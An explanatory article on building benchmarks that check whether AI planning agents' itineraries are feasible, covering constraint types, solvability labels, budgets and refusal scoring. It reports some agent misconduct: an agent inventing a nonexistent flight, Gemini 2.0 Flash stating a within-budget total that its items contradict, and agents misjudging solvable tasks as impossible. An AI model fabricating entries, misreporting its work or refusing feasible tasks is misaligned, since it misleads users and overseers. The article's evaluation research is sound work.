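# Designing benchmarks that check whether an AI agent's plan is feasible

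## What it means to check a plan rather than match an answer

A planning agent is a large language model that can call software tools and must return a plan, such as an itinerary, a work schedule or a shopping cart. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer. A program can score an arithmetic task by comparing the agent's answer with the one right answer, but a planning task seldom has only one. For example, two people who plan the same weekend away for the same friend will pick different restaurants, and both weekends may go well.

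Some benchmarks therefore run code on the plan itself instead of comparing it with a reference answer. The code tests whether a person could carry out the plan, whether it meets the user's request, and whether it respects rules the user wouldn't need to state, such as a museum's closing time. A plan is feasible if it passes every check that applies to its task. Most of these benchmarks concern travel, where a plan can read well and still fail in practice. Futurism's *Travel Agent* relays a BBC report of a couple stranded on a mountaintop in Japan after ChatGPT gave them the wrong opening times for a path. A reader can't detect such an error from the wording of the advice, only by checking the path's actual hours.

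### Why a reference answer falls short

Suppose a town has ten suitable restaurants and a traveller needs seven meals there without eating at the same place twice. There are 604,800 ways to arrange the meals, even before choosing a hotel or a train. A benchmark that stored one of these and marked the rest wrong would mostly measure luck. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this as a weakness of code-based graders, which can be "brittle to valid variations". The guide also describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the test as written, although by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the user.

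Matching can work when the builders give a task only one solution. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) does this for trips around Europe. One request describes a 14-day trip with six days in Florence, five in Barcelona and five in Helsinki, direct flights only, and a friend to meet in Florence between day 9 and day 14. (A travel day counts for both cities, so sixteen city days fit into fourteen.) Direct flights link Barcelona with each of the other cities, but none links Florence with Helsinki, so Barcelona has to come in the middle. Florence has to come last because of the dates for meeting the friend, which leaves Helsinki, Barcelona, Florence as the only possible order. A short text-matching program can then pull the cities and days out of the agent's answer and compare them with the stored plan.

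A task can easily end up with more than one valid answer, though. For office meetings, Zheng and colleagues add a preference for the earliest free time, or a period to avoid, so that only one slot works. Their printed sample task, a meeting between Harold and Patrick, includes neither. Harold is free all day, and Patrick's calendar leaves six half-hour slots that start on the hour or the half-hour. The stored answer is 9:30 to 10:00. An agent that proposed noon would satisfy everything in the request but fail an exact match.

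*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses both answer matching and rule-based checking. In the shopping tasks, the agent must fill a cart, and the builders adjust the product database until exactly one cart is best, so that they can fairly compare the agent's cart with it. In the travel tasks, the agent plans an itinerary minute by minute, and the builders score it with rules. Exact matching is fair only if no other plan would do, which the builder has to guarantee for every task. With a rule-based checker, the builder can skip that guarantee and show that a task has a solution by finding one plan that passes.

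Programs were checking plans before language models existed. In 1998 Drew McDermott released PDDL, a formal language for planning problems in which each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the extended version they wrote for an international planning competition in 2002, and illustrate the basic language with a toy problem. A truck in Rome with half a tank must get to Paris, and a car in Paris with a full tank must get to Rome. Each leg uses half a tank. The truck can drive straight to Paris but would run out of fuel if it went through Berlin, while the car can only go through Berlin. A program can step through any proposed sequence of drives, check before each one that the vehicle is in the right city, the road exists and there is enough fuel, then update the vehicle's position and fuel. At the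 end it tests whether both vehicles have arrived. Three different sequences pass, since the truck may leave before, between or after the car's two legs. Howey, Long and Fox first built the validation tool they present in *VAL* to support the 2002 competition. Howey and Long (2003) say in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that the tool was possible because the language had an agreed meaning, which gave "valid plan" an agreed meaning too. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) applies the tool to plans that language models write, and for ordinary planning tasks accepts any plan that passes, without using a reference plan.

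### From request to score

A PDDL problem is a complete formal description, whereas a traveller's request is in ordinary language and the agent has to find the facts. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language agents can plan under these conditions while meeting many constraints at once. Most earlier tests set a single objective and a fixed answer. TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and researchers still use it. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), for example, reports all its experiments on it. Later benchmarks have much the same parts, and a task passes through them in much the same order.

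Each request began as a list of fields (home city, destination, dates, number of people, budget, special needs), which GPT-4 turned into ordinary English. In one, a party of five from Indianapolis wants to spend a week in three Colorado cities in March 2022, with their pets and a budget of $15,100. They would like entire rooms, and Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food. The agent chooses the three cities.

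The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed database and set of tools that count as the whole world for the task. TravelPlanner's database holds about four million records. Flights make up 99 percent of them, and the rest cover 312 cities, 17,603 driving connections, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay. Xie and colleagues started with public data and kept the real flight times, but invented fares based on the distance flown and assigned restaurants and lodgings to cities at random. As a result, the stored plan for the Colorado trip has the party sleep at "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side" in Grand Junction. Such mismatches don't invalidate the test, because every agent searches the same unchanging records, the code can look up every entry in a plan, and a model cannot answer from what it remembers of the real world.

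The agent searches the database with six tools, one each for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and lodgings. A flight search, for example, takes a departure city, a destination and a date and returns the matching flights. The agent uses the result of each call to choose the next, and saves useful records in a notebook, because only saved records reach the planning step. The agent has at most 30 steps. TravelPlanner also has a simpler mode that gives the agent the records it needs at the start, so that researchers can tell poor planning from poor searching.

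The finished plan lists, for each day, the city, the transport, three meals, the attractions and a place to sleep. The agent writes the plan as text, and a parser turns it into a structured form that code can process. In TravelPlanner, the parser is a language model, GPT-4-Turbo. The checker, a set of scripts, then tests the structured plan against the database and the request, one constraint at a time.

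The strictest score is the final pass rate, the share of tasks whose plan passes every check. GPT-4 reached 0.6 percent in 2024. On a newer benchmark with different tasks, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.2 percent of solvable tasks for the best of 15 agents.

Every TravelPlanner request also has a reference plan, written by a person, that passes every check. This plan proves that the task can be solved, whereas in most benchmarks a stored answer is the answer key. According to the project page of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind the benchmark, a request has no single correct answer, and scripts assess each plan.

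### Three kinds of constraint

Xie and colleagues sort the things that can go wrong with a plan into three kinds. One kind is environment constraints, which are facts about the sandbox that block an otherwise sensible plan, such as a missing flight between two cities or a city with no attractions on record. The request doesn't mention these constraints, so the agent discovers them when a search returns no results, and it then has to change the route or the means of transport.

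Commonsense constraints are rules that the user did not state but that any workable plan must follow. TravelPlanner has eight. Everything in the plan must exist in the sandbox, nothing essential may be missing, each day's activities must be in that day's city, and the route between cities must make sense. Restaurants and attractions may not repeat. The means of transport must be compatible, so a traveler who drives out in their own car cannot fly home. Each stay must also meet the lodging's minimum number of nights.

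Hard constraints are the requirements that the user states, such as the budget, house rules on whether pets or young children may stay, the type of room, the cuisine, and any refusal to fly or to drive. A plan either meets or breaks each one. The easiest requests set only a budget, and the hardest combine three hard constraints.

Environment constraints are not scored separately because their effects show up in other checks. An agent that finds no flight and still writes a plan either invents a flight, which fails the check for real entries, or leaves a gap, which fails the check for completeness. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that invented a flight for a trip from Syracuse to Georgia. It kept searching for flights in 2023, although the database covers 2022, got no results, and wrote a plan around a flight numbered F1234567. The agent's own mistake produced the empty results, so a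 low score on real entries does not by itself show that an environment constraint caused the failure.

Other benchmarks divide hard and soft constraints differently. In *WorldTravel* (2026), the hard constraints govern timing, such as whether a traveller can get from one activity to the next before it starts, while cost and preferences count as soft. The "hard constraint" scores of the two benchmarks therefore measure different things, budgets in one and timing in the other.

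### An invented trip

Two travellers want to spend three days and two nights in one city. Their request has two hard constraints: they have a budget of $800, and their hotel must take pets. Trains cost $240 in total, meals $240 and a museum $30. That adds up to $510 and leaves $290 for the hotel, or $145 a night.

Eight commonsense checks apply as well:

- real entities: every train, hotel, restaurant and museum exists in the sandbox
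- complete plan: no missing meal, journey or night's lodging
- right city: each activity is where the travellers are that day
- sensible route: the trip starts and ends at home, with no impossible jumps
- no repeated restaurant
- no repeated attraction
- minimum stay: the booking is long enough for the hotel to accept it
- opening hours: each visit falls while the place is open

The first seven have counterparts in TravelPlanner, but it cannot check opening hours. A checker can test only what the sandbox records, and TravelPlanner's attraction records give a name, an address, contact details and coordinates but no hours. DeepPlanning's records include opening hours, and the benchmark checks plans against them.

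Three agents each return a plan with a different hotel, and one plan also has a different time for the museum visit. All three hotels take pets.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, per night | $120 | $170 | $140 |
| Two-night stay allowed | no, three-night minimum | yes | yes |
| Museum visit | after closing time | during opening hours | during opening hours |
| Total cost | $750 | $850 | $790 |
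| Hard constraints passed | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Commonsense checks passed | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Feasible | no | no | yes |

Plan A cannot be booked, although it appears cheaper and meets both stated requirements with $50 to spare. Its hotel does not accept two-night stays, and paying for a third night would bring the total to $870. The budget check therefore passed a price the travellers cannot get. Agents make similar mistakes in examples printed by Xie and colleagues. One plan, for three people visiting Atlanta, books two nights at a property that has a three-night minimum and refuses children under ten, although the party had asked for a place that accepts them. In another, the traveller takes an 8:20 morning flight out of Houston and then visits a museum and has lunch in Houston.

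Plan B fails only the budget test, and would pass with another $50. Plan C passes all ten tests and is the cheapest plan in this sandbox that does. Qi and colleagues call feasibility a conjunction, meaning that a plan must meet every requirement at once. By that standard, plan B is as infeasible as plan A, even though it passes nine of the ten tests.

Suppose the builders stored plan C as an answer key and scored plans by their similarity to it. Plan B differs from plan C in one entry, the hotel. A copy of plan C that moves one lunch to another restaurant at the same price also differs in one entry, so the two would get the same score. The checker rejects plan B because the travellers cannot afford it, and accepts the copy with the new lunch.

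## Building tasks whose solvability is known

Builders have to find out whether each task has a solution before they give it to an agent, because the right answer depends on it. Plan B cost $50 more than the travellers had, which counts against the agent only because plan C was feasible. If no plan could have met the budget, the agent should have said so, and any itinerary would have been wrong. A checker alone cannot establish that a task is unsolvable, because it tests one plan at a time, and the next plan might pass even after a hundred have been rejected.

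One passing plan proves that a task is solvable, but to prove that a task is infeasible, builders must rule out every plan the sandbox allows. TravelPlanner wrote its requests first and then looked for plans. DeepPlanning worked backwards from a solution, and TREK calculated the cost of a solution before setting the budget.

### Writing the request first

Xie and colleagues began each TravelPlanner request by randomly choosing a departure city, a destination and a range of dates. A three-day trip covered one city, a five-day trip two, and a seven-day trip three. The researchers then added requirements to match the intended difficulty, set a provisional budget using hand-written rules, and had GPT-4 put the request into words.

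At that point nobody knew whether the request could be met, because random selection could easily match a party of eight with pets to a state where no lodging would take them. So 20 graduate students searched for a plan for each request, and a plan counted only if it passed every check in the script. Students spent about 12 minutes on each plan on average and earned $0.80 for it, which comes to roughly 245 hours and $980 for 1,225 requests. Xie and colleagues then reviewed every request and plan and corrected the errors they found.

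Finally, they replaced the provisional budgets, which might have been so generous that many plans would fit, with budgets based on what the students' plans cost. This made the tasks harder. But the students needed only a plan that passed, and had no reason to look for the cheapest one. How tight each budget is therefore depends on how thrifty the student was, and two budgets that look equally strict may admit very different numbers of plans.

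TravelPlanner also uses its reference plans in its simpler mode, which gives the agent the records for the destination cities in the reference plan. The agent does not have to choose the cities, and the records are known to contain a solution.

Searching by hand takes longer as plans become more detailed. *TripCraft* (2025), a later travel benchmark, follows the same procedure but requires finer timing and the location of each stop. Its 25 graduate students needed about 30 minutes per plan.

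Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a trial run to their review of the requests in *VeriTrip*. Reviewers first confirmed that each request had at least one feasible solution in the material available to agents. An agent running on GPT-4.5-preview then attempted every request, and the builders removed those that proved unsolvable in practice. A trial run can catch reviewers' mistakes, but one agent's failure doesn't prove that a task has no solution. If builders discard every task the trial agent fails, they lose some of the hardest solvable tasks, and the rest will favour agents with similar strengths. Xu and colleagues did not release the trial plans or use them as reference answers, so the plans cannot settle later disputes over a task.

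### Starting from a solution

For DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues determined each task's solution before the request was written. They first took a skeleton from the database, which for a travel task means a departure city, a destination and a date. They then added personal requirements from a prepared pool, such as a flight after 7:00 in the morning or the highest-rated restaurant nearby. Next they added environmental constraints, which the request does not mention and the agent can discover only by using its tools. For example, a major attraction might be closed on the planned day, or a flight might have too few seats left. A program adjusted the competing entries in the database until exactly one best solution remained, and a language model then wrote the request. Human experts revised the wording and checked that each task had a solution an agent could reach.

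A builder could have made the invented weekend trip the same way, starting with plan C and then adding the requirement for a pet-friendly hotel and the $800 budget. The builder would then add a trap, the $120 hotel with a three-night minimum that caught plan A. If the database also held a suitable hotel at $130 a night, the builder could raise its price or mark it as full to make plan C the best plan again.

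Such changes are safe because every DeepPlanning task has its own database, with an average of 7,708 records for a travel task. TravelPlanner's requests all share one database, so raising a hotel's price to repair one task could push another task's reference plan over budget.

Only the shopping tasks, which have an answer key, need a single best solution. The method makes tasks less realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that requests assembled from layers of constraints may differ from those of real users. The builders also designed the obstacles, so an agent's score reflects how well it handles the kinds of trouble they thought of.

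### Calculating the label

TREK needs no human search for solutions. Qi and colleagues wrote a script that fills fixed sentence templates with cities, dates and requirements drawn from the database. The script then calculates two costs for the trip. One, written C_min, is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets all the constraints. The other, C_floor, is a floor that no plan for the trip should be able to get under. The script sets the budget by multiplying one of these costs by a random number from a fixed range:

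- For a solvable task with a tight budget, it multiplies C_min by a number from 1.02 to 1.10.
- For a solvable task with a loose budget, it multiplies C_min by a number from 1.35 to 1.80.
- For an infeasible task, it multiplies C_floor by a number from 0.55 to 0.92, and keeps the budget at least $50 or 5 percent below the floor, whichever is more.

It rounds solvable budgets up to a whole dollar and infeasible ones down, so rounding never changes a label. Of the 533 solvable tasks, 267 have tight budgets and 266 have loose ones.

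Setting C_floor too high is worse than setting C_min too high, because it can make a task's label wrong. If the script missed a lower-cost plan when it calculated C_min, the task would still be solvable, with more slack than intended. But if some plan could cost less than C_floor, a task labelled infeasible might have a solution, and an agent that found it would be marked wrong.

As a last step, Qi and colleagues run the checker on every task and keep only those whose calculated label matches the intended one. The script and the checker use the same cost model. For instance, a hotel record holds one nightly price for a room that sleeps two, and both programs calculate the cost of larger parties and longer stays from it in the same way. This prevents disagreements between them, but not shared mistakes. If the cost model left out a charge, the script would set the budget without it and the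 checker would approve the result. Human reviewers, who also looked at the reference plans, might catch such a mistake.

### How much slack a budget needs

In the invented trip, the cheapest passing plan is plan C, at $790. If C_floor is also $790, TREK's procedure would give the following budgets.

| Intended label | Multiplier | Budget for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, tight | 1.02 to 1.10 | $806 to $869 |
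| Solvable, loose | 1.35 to 1.80 | $1,067 to $1,422 |
| Infeasible | 0.55 to 0.92 | $434 to $726 |

The travellers' actual budget of $800 leaves $10 of slack, or 1.3 percent, which puts it between the infeasible and tight ranges. Suppose the builders counted $240 for the trains, but the checker counts $255 because it includes a reservation fee. Every plan needs the trains, so the cheapest one now costs $805 and the task has no solution. An agent that submits plan C fails. An agent that correctly reports that the budget is too low also fails, because the task is still labelled "solvable". The broken task would therefore look difficult in the results.

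With a budget of $806, the task would still be solvable after the same $15 error, with $1 left over. With a budget of $1,067, only an error of more than $277 would make it unsolvable. Qi and colleagues can use margins as thin as 2 percent because they invented every price and calculate every total with one program, but builders who collect prices from websites need wider margins.

VeriTrip puts that room in the checker. The budget check that Xu and colleagues print accepts any plan that costs up to 1.5 times the user's budget, so a $3,000 plan passes for a user with $2,000. Small price differences then don't make a plan fail, but the check no longer tests whether the plan stays within the user's budget. Under the same rule, the weekend travellers could spend $1,200, and plan B would pass. A builder who expects price errors can instead write a higher budget into the request and keep the check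 exact.

The amount of slack also affects what can be inferred from a failure. If the travellers had $1,100, plans B and C would both fit the budget, and an agent that still overspent would probably not be tracking costs at all. With $806, an agent might add up its costs correctly but fail because it never looked for a cheaper hotel.

### Real and invented data

A solvability label also depends on the records behind it. TravelPlanner combines real and invented data, which *TripCraft* calls "semi-synthetic" and argues limits real-world use. *TripCraft*'s own database draws on scraped websites and open map data, but it reuses TravelPlanner's flight records with new dates, and presumably with the same invented fares. Where other records had gaps, *TripCraft* either removed the records or filled in default values, which are also invented and are harder to spot than an error such as a New York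 apartment listed in Colorado.

DeepPlanning's travel records come from real services, including the travel site Fliggy and the map provider Amap. But the builders may alter those records so that a task has only one best solution, and the resulting database may no longer match the real world.

Scraped data makes it hard to guarantee that a task has a solution, because websites change and contradict one another. VeriTrip avoids the changes by using a frozen collection of 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. Xu and colleagues removed advertisements and personal information but deliberately kept outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors. They also extracted facts from the same documents into a database that agents cannot see, and people checked each entry against its source. VeriTrip can therefore test whether an agent knows which page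 to believe, which is impossible with a database that has no contradictions.

TREK has a database of 212,530 invented records. The cities and airports are real, but scripts generated all the flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, with mutually consistent prices, places and times. Qi and colleagues argue that they could not calculate exact labels from scraped data that keeps changing, and that republishing real listings would raise copyright and privacy problems. If they find an error, they can correct it and rerun the scripts to rebuild the database, tasks and reference plans.

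When an invented world uses real city names, an agent can plan from what it remembers about the real cities. Asked for a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Amazon's Nova-Pro booked hotels from TREK's database and then scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower of Thessaloniki. Both landmarks exist, but neither is in the database, so the plan failed the check for valid entries. The failure shows that the agent relied on memory instead of its search results, which is harmful when the memory is out of date. The same habit could go unnoticed in a sandbox built from real listings, because the database would probably include famous landmarks.

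TREK tries to prevent this by telling agents that the database is the complete and correct world for the task, and that they must never refuse because the data look fake. DeepPlanning similarly tells agents to "Completely trust the query results." These instructions are fair inside a sandbox because the checker uses the same records, but they leave both benchmarks unable to test whether an agent would question a luxury hotel at $4 a night, as a careful human travel agent would.

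### Tasks with no solution

In the study *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), human travel agents challenged requests that could not work and proposed alternatives. AI tools rarely did this. They accepted unrealistic requirements and produced plans anyway, which often left travellers to discover the problem afterwards.

A benchmark made up entirely of solvable tasks cannot show whether an agent would refuse an unsolvable one, because an agent that never refuses loses no points. Such a benchmark can even reward never refusing. Xie and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini Pro tended to decline when it had not collected enough information. In TravelPlanner, a refusal scores no higher than a missing plan, while an agent that fills the gaps with invented details still passes some of the individual checks.

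TREK includes 267 infeasible tasks among its 800, with 89 for each of three causes:

- Missing entity: the request insists on a named hotel or attraction, or a type of car, that none of the required cities has.
- Missing route: no direct flight connects two cities that the trip has to link.
- Insufficient budget: the budget is below the cost floor.

In one request, a traveller wants a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, Martinique, with two rooms and a budget of $8,400. The database has no flight between the two cities. A real traveller would change planes, but TREK allows only direct flights, so the trip is impossible under its rules.

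When a trip is impossible, the agent gets credit only if it refuses and names the right cause. The checker computes that cause from the database instead of relying on a stored label. It looks first for a missing entity, then for a missing route, and then compares the budget with the cost floor.

It is hard for an agent to tell an impossible task from an incomplete search. *ATLAS* (2025) presents a planning system that treats the two separately. When its checker finds that no valid plan is possible with the information collected so far, a second component suggests what else to look for. In one example, no lodging in the chosen cities both offers a private room and accepts children under ten, so the component suggests trying a different city.

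An infeasible task is fair only if the agent can use its tools to confirm that something does not exist. Otherwise, a correct refusal is partly a guess. A TREK hotel search returns ten results per city by default, so a hotel missing from the list may still exist. Qi and colleagues added a way to look up hotels and attractions by name, and they instruct agents to use it before reporting that something is missing. Agents can also sort flights and hotels by price, which helps them judge whether a budget is too low.

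### What the refusal scores measure

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 agents tested on TREK, correctly diagnosed 97.0 percent of the infeasible tasks (259 of 267) but solved only 46.2 percent of the solvable ones. An agent can justify a refusal with one decisive fact, but it has to get every part of a plan right. Since GPT-5.6 misdiagnosed only eight infeasible tasks in total, it must have correctly diagnosed at least 81 of the 89 tasks for each cause of infeasibility.

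A refusal score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent refuses when it shouldn't. An agent that rejected every request and always blamed a missing route would correctly diagnose 33.3 percent of the infeasible tasks, and two of the agents did worse. Qi and colleagues also report how often each agent misjudged feasibility across all 800 tasks, so subtracting its errors on infeasible tasks gives its errors on solvable ones. GPT-5.6 made 35 errors, eight of them on infeasible tasks, so it misjudged 27 of the 533 solvable tasks, or about 5 percent. The right-hand column below comes from the same calculation.

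| Agent | Infeasible tasks correctly diagnosed | Solvable tasks misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0% | 4% |
| Nova-Pro | 59.9% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.2% | 34% |
| Always refuses, blames the route | 33.3% | 100% |

Some solvable tasks may have been counted as misjudged because the agent never submitted a usable answer. Nova-Pro, for example, often stalled before submitting anything. Even so, the figures show that GPT-5.6 did not get its high score by refusing tasks freely. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B misjudged both solvable and unsolvable tasks.

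*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines impossibility more loosely. Its benchmark, TravelBench, includes 100 unsolvable requests from real users of Amap, sorted into descriptive categories: the agent lacks a necessary tool, the request leaves out necessary information, or the request expresses no clear intention. A request entered the unsolvable set only if three language models all judged it unsolvable. Human reviewers checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 97 percent of them.

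Some of the labels depend on which tools the builders included. Cheng and colleagues count requests for live traffic conditions or reminders as unsolvable because the sandbox has no tool for them. Adding one tool would change the right answer to such a request from a refusal to a solution. In TREK, by contrast, anyone can confirm an infeasible label by running a calculation on the database.

TravelBench's scoring is also simpler. The agent has to put a fixed tag in its first response, and the scorer checks only for that tag, so the agent doesn't have to give the cause. An agent that always wrote the tag would score 100 percent on this part of the benchmark but do badly on the solvable parts. Actual scores ranged from 35 percent for GPT-4.1 to 94 percent for a version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2.

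A model that can recognise an impossible request when asked about it may still try to fulfil it when acting as an agent. The three models that supplied the labels were also tested, and each had judged all 100 requests unsolvable when asked directly. When they had to handle the same requests as agents, GPT-5.1 flagged 80 percent, Qwen-Plus 84 percent and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B only 52 percent.

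TREK's instructions make it easier to recognize an infeasible request. They list the three possible causes, tell the agent to name one, and explain that a required leg cannot be flown if a flight search returns nothing. The agent can run three known tests instead of working out for itself what might be wrong, but real users' requests don't come with such a list. The 97.0 percent is good evidence that GPT-5.6 can run these tests, but weaker evidence that it would notice a problem nobody had described.

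The list is probably only part of the explanation. TravelBench also tells agents to give up when information or a tool is missing, and many still don't. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 51 percent of the unsolvable requests in TravelBench, compared with the 91.0 percent it diagnosed in TREK. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that a database search can settle TREK's cases, whereas in TravelBench an agent has to judge whether a vague request contains enough information to act on. The list also helps with scoring, because code can match one of three named causes more easily than it can judge a free-form explanation.

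Some impossible trips do not fit a single cause on the list. Suppose plan C's hotel closed, leaving the weekend travellers with one hotel that has a three-night minimum and another that would take them over budget. TREK's checker would presumably give the budget as the cause, although an agent could reasonably blame the three-night minimum. Qi and colleagues describe their three causes as a starting point and suggest adding opening-hour conflicts and capacity limits. Builders could also measure how much the list helps by comparing scores on one cause when the instructions include it and when they omit it.

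## Writing user requirements as hard constraints

Once benchmark builders know that a task has a solution, they need code that checks whether an agent's plan meets each of the user's requirements. "We have $800" is easy to code as a comparison between two numbers, but "We'd like a hotel near the station" is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as near.

### Five kinds of requirement

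Xie and colleagues avoid most of these decisions in TravelPlanner by allowing only five kinds of hard constraint. All except the budget take their values from a short list:

- budget: the most the whole trip may cost
- room rule: the lodging must not forbid what the party needs, which may be parties, smoking, children under 10, pets or visitors
- room type: an entire room, a private room, a shared room, or anything except a shared room
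- cuisine: Chinese, American, Italian, Mexican, Indian, Mediterranean or French
- transport: no flights, or no self-driving

The weekend travellers' request contains a budget and a room rule. Two short tests cover it, and both take their prices and house rules from the database:

```
BUDGET TEST
total = 0
for each train journey:  total = total + fare × travellers
for each meal:           total = total + price per person × travellers
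for each museum visit:   total = total + ticket × travellers
for each night booked:   total = total + room price × rooms
pass if total is at most 800

PET TEST
for each night booked:   fail if the hotel's rules include "No pets"
otherwise pass
```

Travellers say what they need, but house rules list what guests may not do, so the pet test looks for a rule against pets. The pet and budget tests would both pass a plan with no hotel, because there would be no house rule to break and the trip would cost less. A hard-constraint score therefore means little for a plan that fails the commonsense check for completeness.

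### Why the checker recomputes the total

Each cost in the budget test has its own multiplier. Fares, meals and tickets depend on the number of people, and lodging depends on rooms and nights. Taxi costs depend on the number of cars. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of trips between ten Chinese cities, counts one taxi for every four people, so a party of five pays for two. A wrong multiplier can reverse a verdict. If the checker counted one night in plan B's hotel instead of two, it would get $680 instead of $850 and pass the plan.

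The checker also can't rely on the agent's own figures. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) describes a request with a 3,000 RMB limit, for which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a plan with a stated total of 2,930 RMB. The plan's items added up to 5,420 RMB, and the flights alone cost 4,000. TravelEval's answer format includes a field where the model marks whether its plan is within budget, and a checker that relied on such declarations would have passed this plan.

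Adding up the plan's items would have caught that mistake, but it would miss a wrong price. Suppose the agent listed plan B's hotel at $140 a night instead of $170. The items would then add up to $790, and only a check against the database would reveal the missing $60. Wrong prices are common when models plan without tools. Chen and colleagues compared the costs that models gave with the actual costs, and the gap was 7 percent of the true total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28 percent for GPT-4o mini.

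Under the same simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed within budget in 31 percent of its plans and GPT-4o in 38 percent. Neither model could look up prices, so the scores partly reflect missing information and not just poor budgeting. Claude Code, an agent that can use tools, stayed within budget on 57 percent of 250 sampled requests. It also ran on a newer version of Claude, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

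### Local and global constraints

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) divides TravelPlanner's requirements by how much of the plan they affect. Local constraints apply to particular elements, such as the type of hotel room or the cuisine of a restaurant, while global constraints apply to the whole itinerary, the main example being the budget.

The weekend travellers' need for a pet-friendly hotel is a local constraint, because an agent can meet it by filtering the list of hotels, regardless of the rest of the plan. The budget is a global constraint because it applies to the plan's total cost. Plan B's hotel is too expensive only because the trains, meals and museum cost $510, and it would be affordable if the trains were $50 cheaper. Local constraints mainly test whether the agent understood the request and picked a suitable record, while global constraints test whether it kept track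 of all its choices and revised one when the total was wrong.

An average over both kinds of constraint can hide this difference. If every request has a budget and two local constraints, an agent that always overspends but meets both local constraints will pass 67 percent of the constraints without completing a single task. Benchmark builders should report the pass rate for the budget separately.

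### A language for requirements

TravelPlanner's fixed list of five slots leaves out many things travellers ask for. Shao and colleagues point out that it cannot express "spend no more than 1,000 RMB on food" or "arrive in Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day", even if the plan contains every price and time needed to check them. With a fixed list, a benchmark builder has to write a new test for each new kind of requirement.

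ChinaTravel has a small programming language for writing user requirements, with a syntax close to Python's. It has 35 basic functions, most of which retrieve one fact, such as an activity's type, cost or starting time, a restaurant's cuisine, or the distance between two places. Builders combine them with arithmetic, comparisons, sets, loops, conditions, and the words "and", "or" and "not". To check the food budget, the code loops through the activities, adds up the costs of the meals and compares the total with 1,000. Replacing "meals" with "attractions" turns this into a limit on ticket spending.

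One of the printed requests comes from a person in Chengdu who wants to spend two days alone in Chongqing on 3,000 RMB, travelling by train, eating hotpot and seeing Hongya Cave. Shao and colleagues translate these wishes into four tests, which amount to the following:

```
total = 0;  transport, cuisines, sights = empty sets
for each activity in the plan:
    add its cost and the cost of local transport to total
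    if it is a train or a flight:  add "train" or "flight" to transport
    if it is a meal:               add the restaurant's cuisine to cuisines
    if it is an attraction:        add its name to sights

pass if total is at most 3000
    and transport is exactly {train}
    and cuisines includes hotpot
    and sights includes Hongya Cave
```

The code checks the train and hotpot requirements differently. The set of transport types must contain only trains, so a plan with a flight home would fail. The set of cuisines only has to include hotpot, so the traveller may eat other food as well. A form with one slot for transport and another for cuisine doesn't show this difference, so the builder has to specify it in the code that checks each slot.

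The language allowed the benchmark to use requests written by people. Shao and colleagues count 15 types of constraint in their synthetic requests and 100 types in a test set of 1,000 human-written requests. GPT-4o drafted the code for the human requests, five annotators corrected it, and three of the benchmark's developers checked it twice. They discarded requests they could not verify in the sandbox, so even an open-ended language covers only what the database records. To add a new concept, such as how scenic an attraction is, a builder adds a field to the database and a function that reads it.

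A fixed list also makes a benchmark easier for systems that translate the request into formal constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that systematically searches for a solution. Shao and colleagues cite one such system that solved 97 percent of TravelPlanner's tasks. Their own planner, which works in a similar way with DeepSeek-V3, solved 37.0 percent of 154 human requests in ChinaTravel. When they gave it a correct translation of each request, it solved 45.4 percent with up to five minutes of searching, so mistranslation explains only some of the failures.

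ChinaTravel's cost function reads the cost that the agent wrote in the plan, so a false price could satisfy the budget test. Separate checks therefore have to compare each price with the database. In one experiment, GPT-4o planned trips for the easiest requests, alternating between reasoning and calling tools. Of its plans, 70.6 percent passed every test of the user's requirements, but none passed all the checks against the sandbox. ChinaTravel therefore reports an additional score that counts a requirement as met only if the whole plan passes the sandbox checks, and GPT-4o scored zero on this measure.

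### Vague wording

Human requests often contain words that match nothing in the database. "Local food" means Benbang cuisine in Shanghai and Beijing cuisine in Beijing. In ChinaTravel's human test set, 78.4 percent of the coded requirements require this kind of inference, compared with 5.4 percent in TravelPlanner. Shao and colleagues blanked out the inferred terms and asked models to fill them in. DeepSeek-V3 got 76 percent right and GPT-4o 53 percent.

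Some of the official answers are debatable too. For a family whose children cannot eat spicy food, Shao and colleagues want the agent to exclude Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. That test would accept a Hunan restaurant, although Hunan food is also known for its chillies, and would reject a Sichuan restaurant that serves mild dishes.

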